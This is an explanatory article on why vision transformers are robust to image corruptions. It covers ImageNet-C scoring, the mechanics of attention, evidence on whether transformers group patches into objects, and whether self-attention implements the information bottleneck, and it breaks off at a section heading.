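# Visual grouping and the information bottleneck as explanations of why vision transformers resist image corruptions

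## What are image corruptions, self-attention and channel attention?

Corruption robustness is how well an image classifier trained on clean photographs keeps its accuracy when noise, blur, bad weather or compression degrades the images it labels. Neural networks are weak at this. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a degraded photograph of a bicycle that is labelled as a motorbike.

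For most of the 2010s, the standard image classifier was the convolutional network, which represents an image by combining information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, divides the image into patches and uses self-attention to relate every patch to every other. Several groups soon reported that transformers lost much less accuracy on degraded images than convolutional networks did. *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proposes one explanation, that self-attention gathers the patches into object-like groups and discards irrelevant detail in the process. The paper links this to the information bottleneck, the principle of compressing an input as far as possible while keeping the information it carries about a chosen target. Judging this explanation requires a measure of robustness and a fairly exact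 account of the operations involved.

### ImageNet-C and its two scores

The usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They ran fifteen corruption algorithms over those images, in four families:

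- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (the last is a colour version of salt-and-pepper speckle);
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and altered brightness;
- digital: altered contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, making 75 corrupted versions of the image set. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption from image to image, so that no two pictures have the same fog. Under the protocol, researchers train networks on ordinary images and keep these corruptions out of training. The test therefore measures a network's average performance across many kinds of damage that it was not trained on. Adversarial robustness is a network's worst-case performance under tiny changes that an attacker tailors to that network, and a result about one kind of robustness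 need not carry over to the other.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of a fixed reference, AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that the network mislabels under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Then

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

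The second quantity is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Authors usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100. Lower is better. ResNet-50, a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters that is the usual baseline in this literature, scores 76.7. Its corruption errors range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass, so it makes 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on brightness and 89% as many on frosted glass. Because each error rate is divided by AlexNet's, an extra point of error raises the mCE more on a mild corruption such as brightness, where AlexNet makes few errors, than on a severe one.

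Zhou and colleagues add a second score, the retention rate, which is accuracy on corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Their plain ResNet-50 labels 76.0% of clean images correctly and 38.8% of corrupted ones, so its retention rate is 38.8/76.0, or 51%.

The two scores can disagree. The mCE depends only on how many corrupted images a network gets wrong, so a network that is better on everything will have a lower mCE even if corruption lowers its accuracy just as much. The retention rate cancels out the clean accuracy, so even a classifier that guesses at random among 1,000 classes retains 100% of its accuracy. Three networks from Zhou and colleagues show the disagreement. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network from 2022.

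| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Retention rate | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 38.8% | 51% | 76.7 |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 58.1% | 73% | 56.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 59.1% | 72% | 54.8 |

ConvNeXt-T has the better mCE but ViT-S has slightly better retention, so whether transformers look like the more robust family depends on the metric. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar conflict in 2019. Their relative mCE subtracts each network's clean error before comparing it with AlexNet. By that measure, robustness had if anything declined between AlexNet and ResNet, although the ordinary mCE had fallen by more than twenty points. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests a newer kind of model, which answers questions about images, and there too the models with the lowest mCE are not the ones that degrade least.

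Not every number labelled "mCE" is on the same scale. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, which shifts results a little. Some gaps are too large to explain this way. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports an mCE of 42.8 for a small transformer with 79.9% clean accuracy. The ViT-S in the table above has the same clean accuracy, but its mCE is 56.2 and its average error on corrupted images is 41.9%. The 42.8 is almost certainly an average error that was not divided by AlexNet's. Comparisons within that paper are still sound, but its mCE figures are not comparable with the 76.7 of ResNet-50.

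### Inside a transformer block

A vision transformer first cuts the image into equal square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear layer turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of $d$ numbers, called a token, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. The tokens form a table $X$ with one column per token and one row per channel, so channel 5 is the fifth number in every token. The network then passes the table through a stack of blocks, often twelve, that have the same structure but different learned weights.

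The first half of a block is self-attention. Three learned matrices turn each token $\mathbf{x}_i$ into three new vectors, a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score for how well the two match. Division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, and a softmax turns them into positive weights:

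$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{k}_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \mathbf{z}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j .$$

The new token $\mathbf{z}_i$ is a weighted average of all the values. Suppose there are three tokens and the scores for one query are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for the first, second and third values.

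The sum in the denominator runs over the keys, so the weights for a given query add up to one. A larger weight on one token therefore means smaller weights on the rest, and Zhou and colleagues regard this competition as a way of selecting tokens. The weights a token receives from different queries have no fixed sum, so one token may receive large weights from every query and another almost none.

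In practice, the block runs self-attention several times in parallel by splitting the channels among several heads. With 384 channels and 8 heads, for example, each head works on 48 channels. Each head computes its own queries, keys and weights, so one may weight patches by colour while another weights patches along an outline. The block then joins the heads' outputs end to end and mixes them with another learned matrix.

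The second half of the block is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which has two linear layers with a smooth nonlinearity between them. It processes each token separately with the same weights, so it recombines channels within a patch, and information moves between patches only in the attention step. Both halves also have skip connections, which add a step's input to its output, and normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a steady range.

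A convolution slides a filter, a small grid of learned weights (say 3 by 3), across the image. The output at each position is a weighted sum of the inputs under the grid, taken over all channels. A single convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so it takes many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image, whereas one attention step can combine information from opposite corners. A filter's weights also stay fixed after training, while the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are computed from each image. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) describes convolution as having strong built-in assumptions of locality and indifference to where in the image a pattern occurs. A transformer has fewer such assumptions and has to learn more from data, and the original vision transformer overtook ResNets only as the pre-training set grew.

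### Attention over channels

Self-attention weights patches. The same idea can run along the other side of the table, over channels, and it did so in convolutional networks well before vision transformers existed. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) introduced a simple version, SE for short, as a remedy for the short reach of convolution. Let $u_c(i,j)$ be the value of channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ in a feature map of height $H$ and width $W$. The squeeze step averages each channel over the whole image, the excitation step computes one gate per channel from those averages, and the last step multiplies:

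$$z_c=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}u_c(i,j),\qquad \mathbf{s}=\sigma\big(W_2\,\delta(W_1\mathbf{z})\big),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{u}}_c=s_c\,\mathbf{u}_c .$$

Here $\delta$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The matrix $W_1$ shrinks the list of averages, by a factor of 16 in the standard setting, and $W_2$ expands it again.

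Take a feature map with three channels and four positions. Channel 1 has the values 4, 2, 0, 2; channel 2 has 1, 1, 0, 0; channel 3 has 1, 1, 1, 1. The averages are 2, 0.5 and 1. Let $W_1$ shrink them to a single number with weights 1, −1 and 0.5, which gives 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the ReLU leaves that alone. Let $W_2$ expand it with weights 1, −1 and 0, which gives 2, −2 and 0. The sigmoids of these are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.50. Channel 1 passes almost intact, channel 2 nearly vanishes and channel 3 is halved, at every position alike. (The weights are made up for the example; a real network learns them.)

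Because each gate has its own sigmoid, all of them can be close to 1 at once. SE increases a ResNet-50's computation by only about 0.26% and adds about 2.5 million parameters.

A second kind of channel attention copies self-attention more literally. Zhou and colleagues take it from XCiT, a transformer of 2021 by El-Nouby and colleagues, and write its weights, for a token table $Z$ with $d$ channels and $n$ tokens, as

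$$A=\mathrm{Softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W'_Q Z)(W'_K Z)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

Ordinary self-attention produces an $n \times n$ matrix with one entry for each pair of tokens, whereas $A$ is $d \times d$, with one entry for each pair of channels. An entry is large when two channels, after the learned transformations $W'_Q$ and $W'_K$, tend to be active at the same patches, so $A$ is essentially a covariance matrix without the means subtracted. Multiplying the features by $A$ replaces each channel with a weighted mixture of channels, in which channels that vary together reinforce one another.

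If the activity of channel 2 in the small example moves from the first two positions to the last two, it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. Its average is still 0.5, so the SE gates do not change, but its dot product with channel 1 falls from 6 to 2. Unlike SE, which uses only how strongly each channel responds overall, covariance attention depends on whether channels respond in the same places. However, its matrix grows with the square of the number of channels, which becomes a burden in networks whose late stages are wide. Zhou and colleagues designed the channel gate of their Fully Attentional Network (FAN) partly to avoid computing such a large matrix.

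### The dispute of 2021 and 2022

With standard training, vision transformers clearly outperformed convolutional networks on corrupted images. Zhou and colleagues report that a basic ViT-S leads a plain ResNet-50 by 1.9 points on clean images (77.9% against 76.0%) and by 15.4 points on corrupted ones (54.2% against 38.8%). *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) called attention crucial to this advantage, hypothesizing that it helps a network use context from across the image.

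But a transformer and a ResNet differ in more than attention, including the optimiser, schedule and data augmentation (artificial variation that researchers add to training images) used to train them. Yang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 at 76.7 mCE with ordinary training and 66.5 with a modern recipe. Model size also confounded comparisons. Bai and colleagues objected that earlier studies had compared ResNet-50 with a transformer that had more than three times as many parameters, and *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) also calls many of the early comparisons unfair. When Bai and colleagues matched size and tuned the recipe, the transformer kept a lead on ImageNet-C, which they credited to its self-attention-like architecture.

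ConvNeXt, a later network built from standard convolutional parts without self-attention, scored well above ResNet-50 on corrupted images and also beat Swin, a transformer that confines attention to small windows. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that transformers are much more robust than ResNets, but it is unclear whether they are more robust than newer convolutional networks. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) finds transformers far ahead of ResNets among models trained to match pictures with captions. In *uTHCD-C* (2026), a test on corrupted Tamil handwriting, ConvNeXt has a lower mCE than Swin (0.75 against 0.83, relative to a different reference network).

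In 2022, ConvNeXt challenged the claim that attention makes vision transformers robust, because it was similarly robust without attention. Attention was therefore either not a cause or only one of several. Zhou and colleagues took the second view and proposed that attention contributes by grouping patches.

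## Do vision transformers group image patches into objects?

Visual grouping means gathering the parts of an image that belong together, such as the patches of one object, into a single unit. Psychologists studied it about a century before vision transformers existed. Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, described it in a remark that Zhou and colleagues quoted in their talk slides: "I stand at the window and see a house, trees, sky." He added that in theory he could count 327 brightnesses and shades of colour, but that this is not what he sees. The Gestalt psychologists looked for the cues that make people see parts as a unit, such as nearness, similar colour and contours that continue smoothly. Computer vision researchers later took up the same problem, writing programs that divide an image into regions before identifying what the regions are.

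Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain does part of this grouping through "association fields", long-range connections in the visual cortex that link distant points with similar local features. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compares these connections to self-attention.

Similar parts often belong to the same object, but not always. A network that groups patches by appearance may produce neat-looking regions on most photographs, but it will split a person in a red shirt and blue trousers and merge two red cars parked bumper to bumper. Most of the disagreement about how transformers group patches concerns the difference between grouping by appearance and grouping by object.

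### Object outlines in attention maps

Zhou and colleagues started from an observation by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. Caron and colleagues trained vision transformers without labels, using a method they named DINO, which has two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. Both receive crops of the same photograph, but only the student receives the small ones. Training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output, so the student has to produce, from a small piece of a dog, the output that the teacher produces from most of the picture. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

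The network also has an extra class token that collects information from the whole image. In the last block, the attention weights from the class token to the patches form a small picture for each head. In networks trained with DINO, these pictures trace the outlines of objects. Different heads highlighted different things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

Caron and colleagues measured how closely a transformer's attention matches the objects in an image. They kept the patches that held 60% of a head's attention weight and compared the resulting mask with the true object masks in the PASCAL VOC 2012 data set. The score is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. A small transformer with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9% after DINO training, 27.3% after ordinary training with labels, and 22.0% with random weights. With 8-pixel patches, the scores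 were 44.7%, 23.7% and 21.8%.

By this measure, a transformer trained to classify images barely beats an untrained one. This is a problem for the robustness argument, because the transformers whose lead on ImageNet-C needs explaining are mostly supervised. Zhou and colleagues cite Caron and colleagues for the observation that object segmentation emerges in transformers "during image classification", but the striking maps came from networks trained without labels.

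Two other results weaken this contrast. Caron and colleagues also used the patch tokens to follow objects through video, matching each patch to its nearest neighbours in earlier frames. A supervised transformer scored 66.0 and the DINO one 69.9, a much smaller gap than for the attention maps, so the supervised network's tokens do hold a good deal of information about the layout of a scene. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares the attention maps at every layer, using another set of masks. The late maps of supervised networks, and of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, are much worse than those of self-supervised networks, but the early and middle maps are closer. Three other self-supervised methods gave masks comparable to DINO's, and in *ViTAMINS* (2026) all the self-supervised methods tested separate foreground from background.

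### Four vectors and one attention step

A small example shows how attention can group tokens. It has four tokens, each a vector of length 1 in the plane, pointing at 0, 20, 90 and 110 degrees. The first two might be patches of a dog and the other two patches of the lawn behind it. The queries, keys and values all equal the tokens (identity projections), and the scores are divided by a temperature of 1/2 instead of $\sqrt{d}$, which doubles every dot product.

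The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The token at 0 degrees therefore has scores of 2, 1.88, 0 and −0.68 for the four tokens, and the softmax turns these into weights of 0.478, 0.424, 0.065 and 0.033. About 90% of the weight falls on the dog patches. The weighted average of the four vectors is (0.866, 0.240), which points at 15.5 degrees. For the token at 20 degrees the weights are 0.387, 0.437, 0.117 and 0.059, and the average points at 22.5 degrees. The other pair is a mirror image of the first, so its tokens move to 87.5 and 94.5 degrees.

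Each pair has closed up, from 20 degrees apart to 7. But the pairs have also drifted towards each other, because each token gives some weight to the wrong pair (nearly 18% in the case of the token at 20 degrees). The averages are a little shorter than the original vectors, with lengths of 0.90 and 0.84. If we stretch them back to length 1, which is roughly what a normalisation layer does, we can apply the same step again:

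| Rounds | Directions (degrees) | Gap within a pair | Gap between the pairs | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 20, 90, 110 | 20 | 90 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| 1 | 15.5, 22.5, 87.5, 94.5 | 7.0 | 72 | 2.61, 1.39 |
| 2 | 30.3, 33.0, 77.0, 79.7 | 2.7 | 47 | 3.37, 0.63 |
| 3 | 47.2, 47.9, 62.1, 62.8 | 0.7 | 15 | 3.93, 0.07 |
| 4 | 54.7, 54.8, 55.2, 55.3 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 4.00, 0.00 |

(The gap between the pairs is the angle between their midpoints. The last column lists the two nonzero eigenvalues of the 4 by 4 matrix of dot products between tokens, which matters below.)

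After two rounds of attention, the tokens look well grouped, with the two dog tokens close together and the two lawn tokens close together. After four rounds, all four tokens point the same way, because the averaging that formed the groups has also merged them. This is rank collapse, the tendency of repeated attention to make all tokens alike, so that few independent directions remain.

How long the groups last depends on the temperature. At temperature 1/10 instead of 1/2, the softmax gives almost no weight to the far pair. After twelve rounds, a common depth for a vision transformer, the tokens sit in two tight pairs at about 10 and 100 degrees, and the pairs need roughly a thousand rounds to merge. A skip connection also slows the process, so the first round at temperature 1/2 narrows the angle within each pair only from 20 degrees to about 14. The pairs still merge eventually, because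 every output is a positive mixture of all four vectors and so lies between the outermost two. In a real network, the learned projections and the MLP, which this example omits, can push tokens apart again.

*The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) studies this behaviour mathematically in a general setting. It treats the tokens as moving particles and the depth of the network as time, with the same weights at every depth. One step of the proof shows that, after enough time, a suitably rescaled token can only rest near one of finitely many points. It can move from one of these points to another only if the new point has greater length (measured after multiplication by a fixed matrix), so it can never go back. Because there are finitely many points, the token must eventually stop moving between them and settle in a cluster.

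Geshkovski and other colleagues later studied "dynamic metastability", in which tokens linger in several clusters for a long time before they merge, as the pairs do at temperature 1/10. More recent work extends the theory to random weights and, in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape* (2026), to the MLP step. These theorems make clustering a natural outcome of attention, but they don't show that the clusters correspond to objects, because they concern only vectors. Whether the tokens of a dog start out near each other, and far from those of the lawn, depends on what the network has learned.

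### Counting eigenvalues

Zhou and colleagues looked for clusters inside a trained ViT-S and inside FAN-S, the small version of their own network. At each block they took the output tokens $\mathbf{z}_i$ and formed the affinity matrix, whose entries are the dot products

$$S_{ij}=\mathbf{z}_i^{\top}\mathbf{z}_j .$$

They then counted the eigenvalues of $S$ above a small threshold. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along one direction, so it is zero if no token has a component along that direction. Four unit tokens at right angles to one another give the eigenvalues 1, 1, 1 and 1. Two identical pairs, with the pairs at right angles, give 2, 2, 0 and 0, and four identical tokens give 4, 0, 0 and 0. The counts are four, two and one, which equal the number of clusters in these cases.

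The count fell across successive blocks in ViT-S, and even more clearly in FAN-S. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of emerging groups. They also report that Gaussian noise fed into the network weakens over the same blocks, and they describe grouping and robustness as symbiotic in those blocks.

A falling count shows that the tokens occupy fewer directions, so the matrix has low rank, or nearly so. But in the four-vector example, the vectors first form object-like pairs and then collapse completely, and the count falls towards one as the distinction between dog and lawn disappears. With a threshold of 0.1, the count for the table above is two through the second round and one from the third. Someone who saw only the counts would think the third round was more grouped than the second, although it is when the two objects begin to be indistinguishable. Zhou and colleagues never compared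 the count with the number of objects in a picture, which would have helped to distinguish grouping from collapse.

A smaller problem is that low rank and few clusters are different properties: three tight clusters at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane produce only two nonzero eigenvalues. The count also depends on the length of the tokens. Halving every token divides every eigenvalue by four, so if the features shrink from block to block, more eigenvalues fall below a fixed threshold even if no token changes direction. Zhou and colleagues define $S$ without rescaling the tokens, and the noise measure they plot beside the count is also based on the size of the features, so the two curves could fall together for this reason alone. They also don't make clear whether they counted eigenvalues for photographs or for Gaussian noise. Noise contains no objects, so a falling count there would suggest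 collapse.

The cluster pictures are more direct evidence. Zhou and colleagues made them with spectral clustering, an older grouping algorithm that also starts from a matrix of similarities between items. It computes the leading eigenvectors of a normalised version of that matrix and clusters the items using their entries in those eigenvectors as coordinates. Zhou and colleagues passed the tokens of the second-last block through a softmax, correlated them with one another, and coloured each patch by its cluster. On an image covered with artificial snow, FAN's clusters follow the shapes in the scene. In pictures of successive blocks of FAN-S, the clusters appear mainly in the later blocks and become cleaner with depth.

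These pictures rule out total collapse, since fully collapsed tokens would give no meaningful regions, but they are weak evidence for anything more. Spectral clustering divides any set of tokens into as many groups as the user requests. Zhou and colleagues offer the pictures as illustrations and, unlike Caron and colleagues, do not score them against hand-drawn object masks. Grouping by colour and texture would also usually produce clusters that follow a dog's outline.

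### A dimension that falls and then rises

If repeated attention only ever merged tokens, the number of directions in use would fall from the first block to the last. Awadhiya (2025), in *The Inductive Bottleneck*, found another pattern. He trained small vision transformers with DINO on three data sets and measured an effective dimension at each layer. If $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the tokens, then

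$$p_k=\frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

The effective dimension equals the number of channels when the tokens spread evenly over all directions, and 1 when they lie along a single direction. Awadhiya computes the covariance without subtracting the mean, so his matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant factor, as the matrix of dot products between the tokens. Unlike the count, the effective dimension needs no threshold and does not depend on the tokens' overall scale. For the four vectors, it falls from 2.00 to 1.91, 1.55, 1.09 and then 1.00.

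On Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs, the effective dimension was 58.1% of its maximum in the first layer, fell to 30.5% by layers 2 to 4, and rose to 92.5% in the last layer. On CIFAR-100, which has even smaller images, it fell to about 23%. On UC Merced, which contains satellite images where texture matters more than objects, it stayed above 90% in every layer. Awadhiya concludes that the network learns to compress when the data consist of objects, and he suggests that the low point is where the patches of one object come to share a representation.

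The rise in the later layers counts against simple rank collapse, at least in DINO networks, but its link to objects is much weaker. An image of 64 by 64 pixels cut into 4-pixel patches has 256 patch tokens, which can span at most 67% of the network's 384 dimensions. The 92.5% must therefore come from pooling the tokens of many images. It describes how many directions the network uses across a data set, and it could be high even if tokens were tightly grouped within each image. The three data sets also differ in image size. Awadhiya lists as a limitation that he did not force the dimension up or down to see how performance changed.

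### Objects or similar appearance?

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023), in *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, accept that transformers group but argue that they do so by similarity. They describe self-attention as a form of relaxation labelling, an old computer vision technique that repeatedly updates each image element's label to agree with the labels of compatible elements. In their tests, self-attention grouped figures by features such as colour. The four-vector example also groups by similarity, since it moves each vector towards the vectors that resemble it and uses no information about dogs.

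The example compares tokens with each other directly, but in a trained network the score between two tokens depends on the learned query and key matrices, which can make unlike tokens match. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, analysed the product of these matrices in many vision transformers. Early layers attend more to similar tokens, especially in networks trained to classify, and late layers attend more to dissimilar ones. Attention to a dissimilar token can supply context, as when water around a shape suggests a boat, but it is not grouping by similarity. Similarity grouping may therefore describe a classifier's early layers fairly well but its later layers badly.

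The direct way to test for object grouping is to ask whether the tokens contain the information that two patches lie on the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, did this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the tokens of a frozen network. Given tokens $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, their best probe computes

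$$\sigma(\mathbf{x}^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,\mathbf{y}+b),$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ gives the probability that the two patches lie on the same object. The form is close to that of an attention score. Most pairs of patches in a scene lie on different objects, so a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The best layers of a large DINOv2 network (DINOv2 is the successor of DINO) gave 90.2%. A supervised network of the same size class gave 84.2%, CLIP 82.9%, and MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, only 76.3%.

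To test whether the probe was just detecting similar appearance, Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make, and a red boat. In the early layers of the DINOv2 network, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces across the cars and the boat. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same individual object. In the late layers, it grouped all the red cars together. Appearance, object and class each seem to dominate at a different depth, so Mehrani and Tsotsos and their critics may partly be describing different layers.

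A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Li and colleagues found only a modest correlation, about 0.16 to 0.20, between their probe's scores and the attention weights in the middle layers. When they shuffled the part of each token that the probe uses among the patches of an image, the accuracy of instance segmentation, which requires telling one object from the next, fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Injecting the correct object signal instead raised it to 37.0%. The signal does seem useful, but Li and colleagues say that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance, and they tested only segmentation on clean images.

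Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, took over this probe and found that its accuracy hides a strong dependence on distance. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. On same-object pairs in ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, Singal's probe was right 97.5% of the time for objects two to four patches in size and 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. The probability that it links two patches of one object at distance $d$ follows

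$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c .$$

In a test on a second data set, the length scale $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches and the floor $c$ about 0.43. Singal acknowledges that a decline with distance is roughly what one would expect, since neighbouring patches resemble each other. The floor is more informative, and it appears to follow class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at telling apart patches on different objects when the objects shared a class than when they did not. Plain cosine similarity was 5 to 6 points worse. The probe's signal is therefore more than raw resemblance, but a large part of it reflects whether two patches belong to the same class rather than to the same object. That may be enough for ImageNet, where the labels name classes. Singal's paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its measurements cover only one or two networks.

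Adeli and colleagues put the same question to people. They showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots lay on the same object, with distances matched so that nearness alone could not give the answer. The students were right about 90% of the time. Adeli and colleagues then trained a small readout to answer from the last-layer features of various networks at the two dots. These are the accuracies, where guessing would give about 50%:

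| Network | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | self-supervised | 91.9% |
| DINO transformer | self-supervised | 76.5% |
| MAE transformer | self-supervised | 80.7% |
| Transformer | ImageNet labels | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet labels | 60.0% |
| ConvNeXt | trained to imitate DINOv3 | 86.7% |

MAE does well here and poorly in Li and colleagues' test, so whether a network appears to group patches into objects depends on the readout. It also depends on the layer tested, because Li and colleagues found that the supervised transformer's object signal peaked about 40% of the way through the network. A test of only the last layer would miss that peak.

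Of the networks in these rows, the two trained on ImageNet labels are most similar to those in the robustness dispute. The transformer scores about ten points higher than the ConvNeXt, which fits the idea that attention helps grouping. But the training objective makes a larger difference than the architecture. A convolutional network that imitates DINOv3 groups patches far better than a transformer trained on labels. Adeli and colleagues also fine-tuned supervised transformers so that their matrix of similarities between patches matched that of a self-supervised one. The tuned networks separated objects better and predicted the students' reaction times more closely. That matrix is related to the affinity matrix whose eigenvalues Zhou and colleagues counted. Here it does carry information about objects, and the amount depends heavily on how the network was trained.

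## Is self-attention a step of the information bottleneck?

Grouping alone does not explain robustness, because a network could sort the patches of a noisy photograph into neat groups and still carry the noise inside each group. Zhou and colleagues complete the explanation with the information bottleneck (IB), a form of compression that keeps relevant information and drops the rest. They state as a proposition, with a proof, that each self-attention layer performs one step of this compression. The proof contains several errors, and correcting them leads to a different kind of attention from the one in vision transformers. It is still true that attention averages similar tokens and can therefore reduce some kinds of noise.

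### Compression with a target

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) defines the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a chosen second variable, the target. Which details are irrelevant therefore depends on the target. A transcript is far shorter than a recording of the same speech and keeps everything that matters to someone who only wants the words, but it is nearly useless for identifying the speaker. Similarly, falling snow in a photograph is irrelevant if the target is a dog's breed but relevant if the target is the weather.

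The principle measures information by mutual information. For an input $X$ and a compressed code $Z$, it is

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)},$$

the average number of bits that one variable reveals about the other. It is zero if the two are independent. The IB objective, with target $Y$, is to choose the code that minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y).$$

The first term penalizes each bit the code keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit it keeps about the target, with weight $\beta$.

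Suppose four photographs are equally likely, two of dogs and two of boats, and the target is the label. A code could record which photograph it was, or only the label, or nothing:

| Code | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Objective at $\beta=1$ | Objective at $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph number | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 | −1 |
| Label only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | −2 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

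Recording only the label gives an objective one bit lower than recording the photograph at every value of $\beta$, but it is better than recording nothing only if $\beta$ is above 1. This condition holds in general because the code depends on the target only through the input, so it cannot carry more information about the target than about the input. At $\beta=1$ the objective therefore cannot fall below zero, and a code that ignores the image reaches that minimum.

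### Why the solution forms clusters

When the code is a cluster label $c$ and the inputs have an index $i$, Tishby and colleagues give an exact form for the best assignment:

$$q(c\mid i)=\frac{q(c)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(y\mid i)\,\|\,q(y\mid c)\,]\big)}{\sum_{c'}q(c')\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(y\mid i)\,\|\,q(y\mid c')\,]\big)}.$$

Here $q(c\mid i)$ is the probability of assigning input $i$ to cluster $c$, and $q(c)$ is the share of all inputs in that cluster. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}[p\|q]=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, measures how poorly the cluster's distribution over targets approximates the input's own, and is zero when the two are identical. The clusters depend on the assignments, so the formula is applied in a loop that alternates between assigning the inputs and recomputing each cluster's share and its distribution over targets.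 Tishby and colleagues show that the loop converges, though not always to the same solution.

In a simple example, two clusters of equal size predict "dog" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Given a blurry photograph, the probability of "dog" is 0.8. The photograph's divergence is 0.044 from the first cluster and 1.363 from the second (in natural logarithms), so the information bottleneck assigns it to the first with probability 0.93 at $\beta=2$ and practically 1 at $\beta=10$. If the first cluster held only a tenth of the inputs, the probability at $\beta=2$ would fall to 0.61, because the factor $q(c)$ gives larger clusters more weight.

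The formula groups inputs because it depends on a photograph only through the prediction made from it. Two photographs that lead to the same prediction receive the same assignment, however different their pixels, so the code does not preserve the difference between them.

The IB does not always produce clusters. Asoodeh and Calmon (2020), in *Bottleneck Problems*, give a short proof of an older result that if the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, the best code is Gaussian too. Such a code varies smoothly and has no separate groups. This case is close to the setup of Zhou and colleagues, in which the input is a clean signal plus Gaussian noise. If the clean signal is Gaussian, the IB gives a blurred copy of it and no clusters. Groups appear when the data already fall into groups or when the analyst restricts the code to a list of clusters. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2003 paper to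 support their statement that the IB promotes clustered codes, but that paper has problems of its own.

### Clustering points in space

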